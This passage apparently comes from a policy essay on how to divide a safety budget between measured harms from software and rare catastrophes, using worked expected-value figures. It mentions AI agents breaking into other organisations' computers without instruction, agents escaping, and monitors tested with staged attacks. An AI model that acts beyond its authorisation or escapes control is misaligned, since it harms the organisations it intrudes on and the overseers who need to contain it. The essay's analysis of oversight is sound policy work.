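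They also have a good practical argument. A government that spends money on reducing wrongful arrests can check whether wrongful arrests fell. But an office that prevents a catastrophe and an office that does nothing will both report zero catastrophes, so the second could keep its budget for decades. And if a large enough imagined loss can justify any expense, funding will go to whoever imagines the largest loss.

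With the earlier figures, the better way to spend a safety budget depends heavily on the probability of the catastrophe. Suppose a government has $20 million a year to spend. It could cut the $100 million of ordinary harms by a third, saving about $33 million, or pay for inspections that reduce the chance of the $100 billion loss by a tenth. If that chance is 1 per cent a year, the inspections save $100 million a year on average and are clearly better. If it is 0.1 per cent, they save $10 million, which is less than they cost. The two options are equally good at about one in 300, and incident statistics can't show whether the true chance is higher or lower than that.

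This makes it unwise to abandon work on measured harms because of anyone's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe. It is also unwise to treat the lack of an estimate as a probability of zero, particularly now that agents have broken into other organisations' computers without being instructed to. Measures that help with both measured harms and possible catastrophes are the sensible place to start. Reliable logs and independent investigators would help a wrongly arrested person find out what the software did and help a regulator find out how an agent escaped.

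Spending that serves only to prevent catastrophes should be tied to targets that someone can check, so that an office that did nothing would fail within a year. The targets could include the share of staged attacks that a company's monitors catch or the time it takes to shut down a runaway agent.
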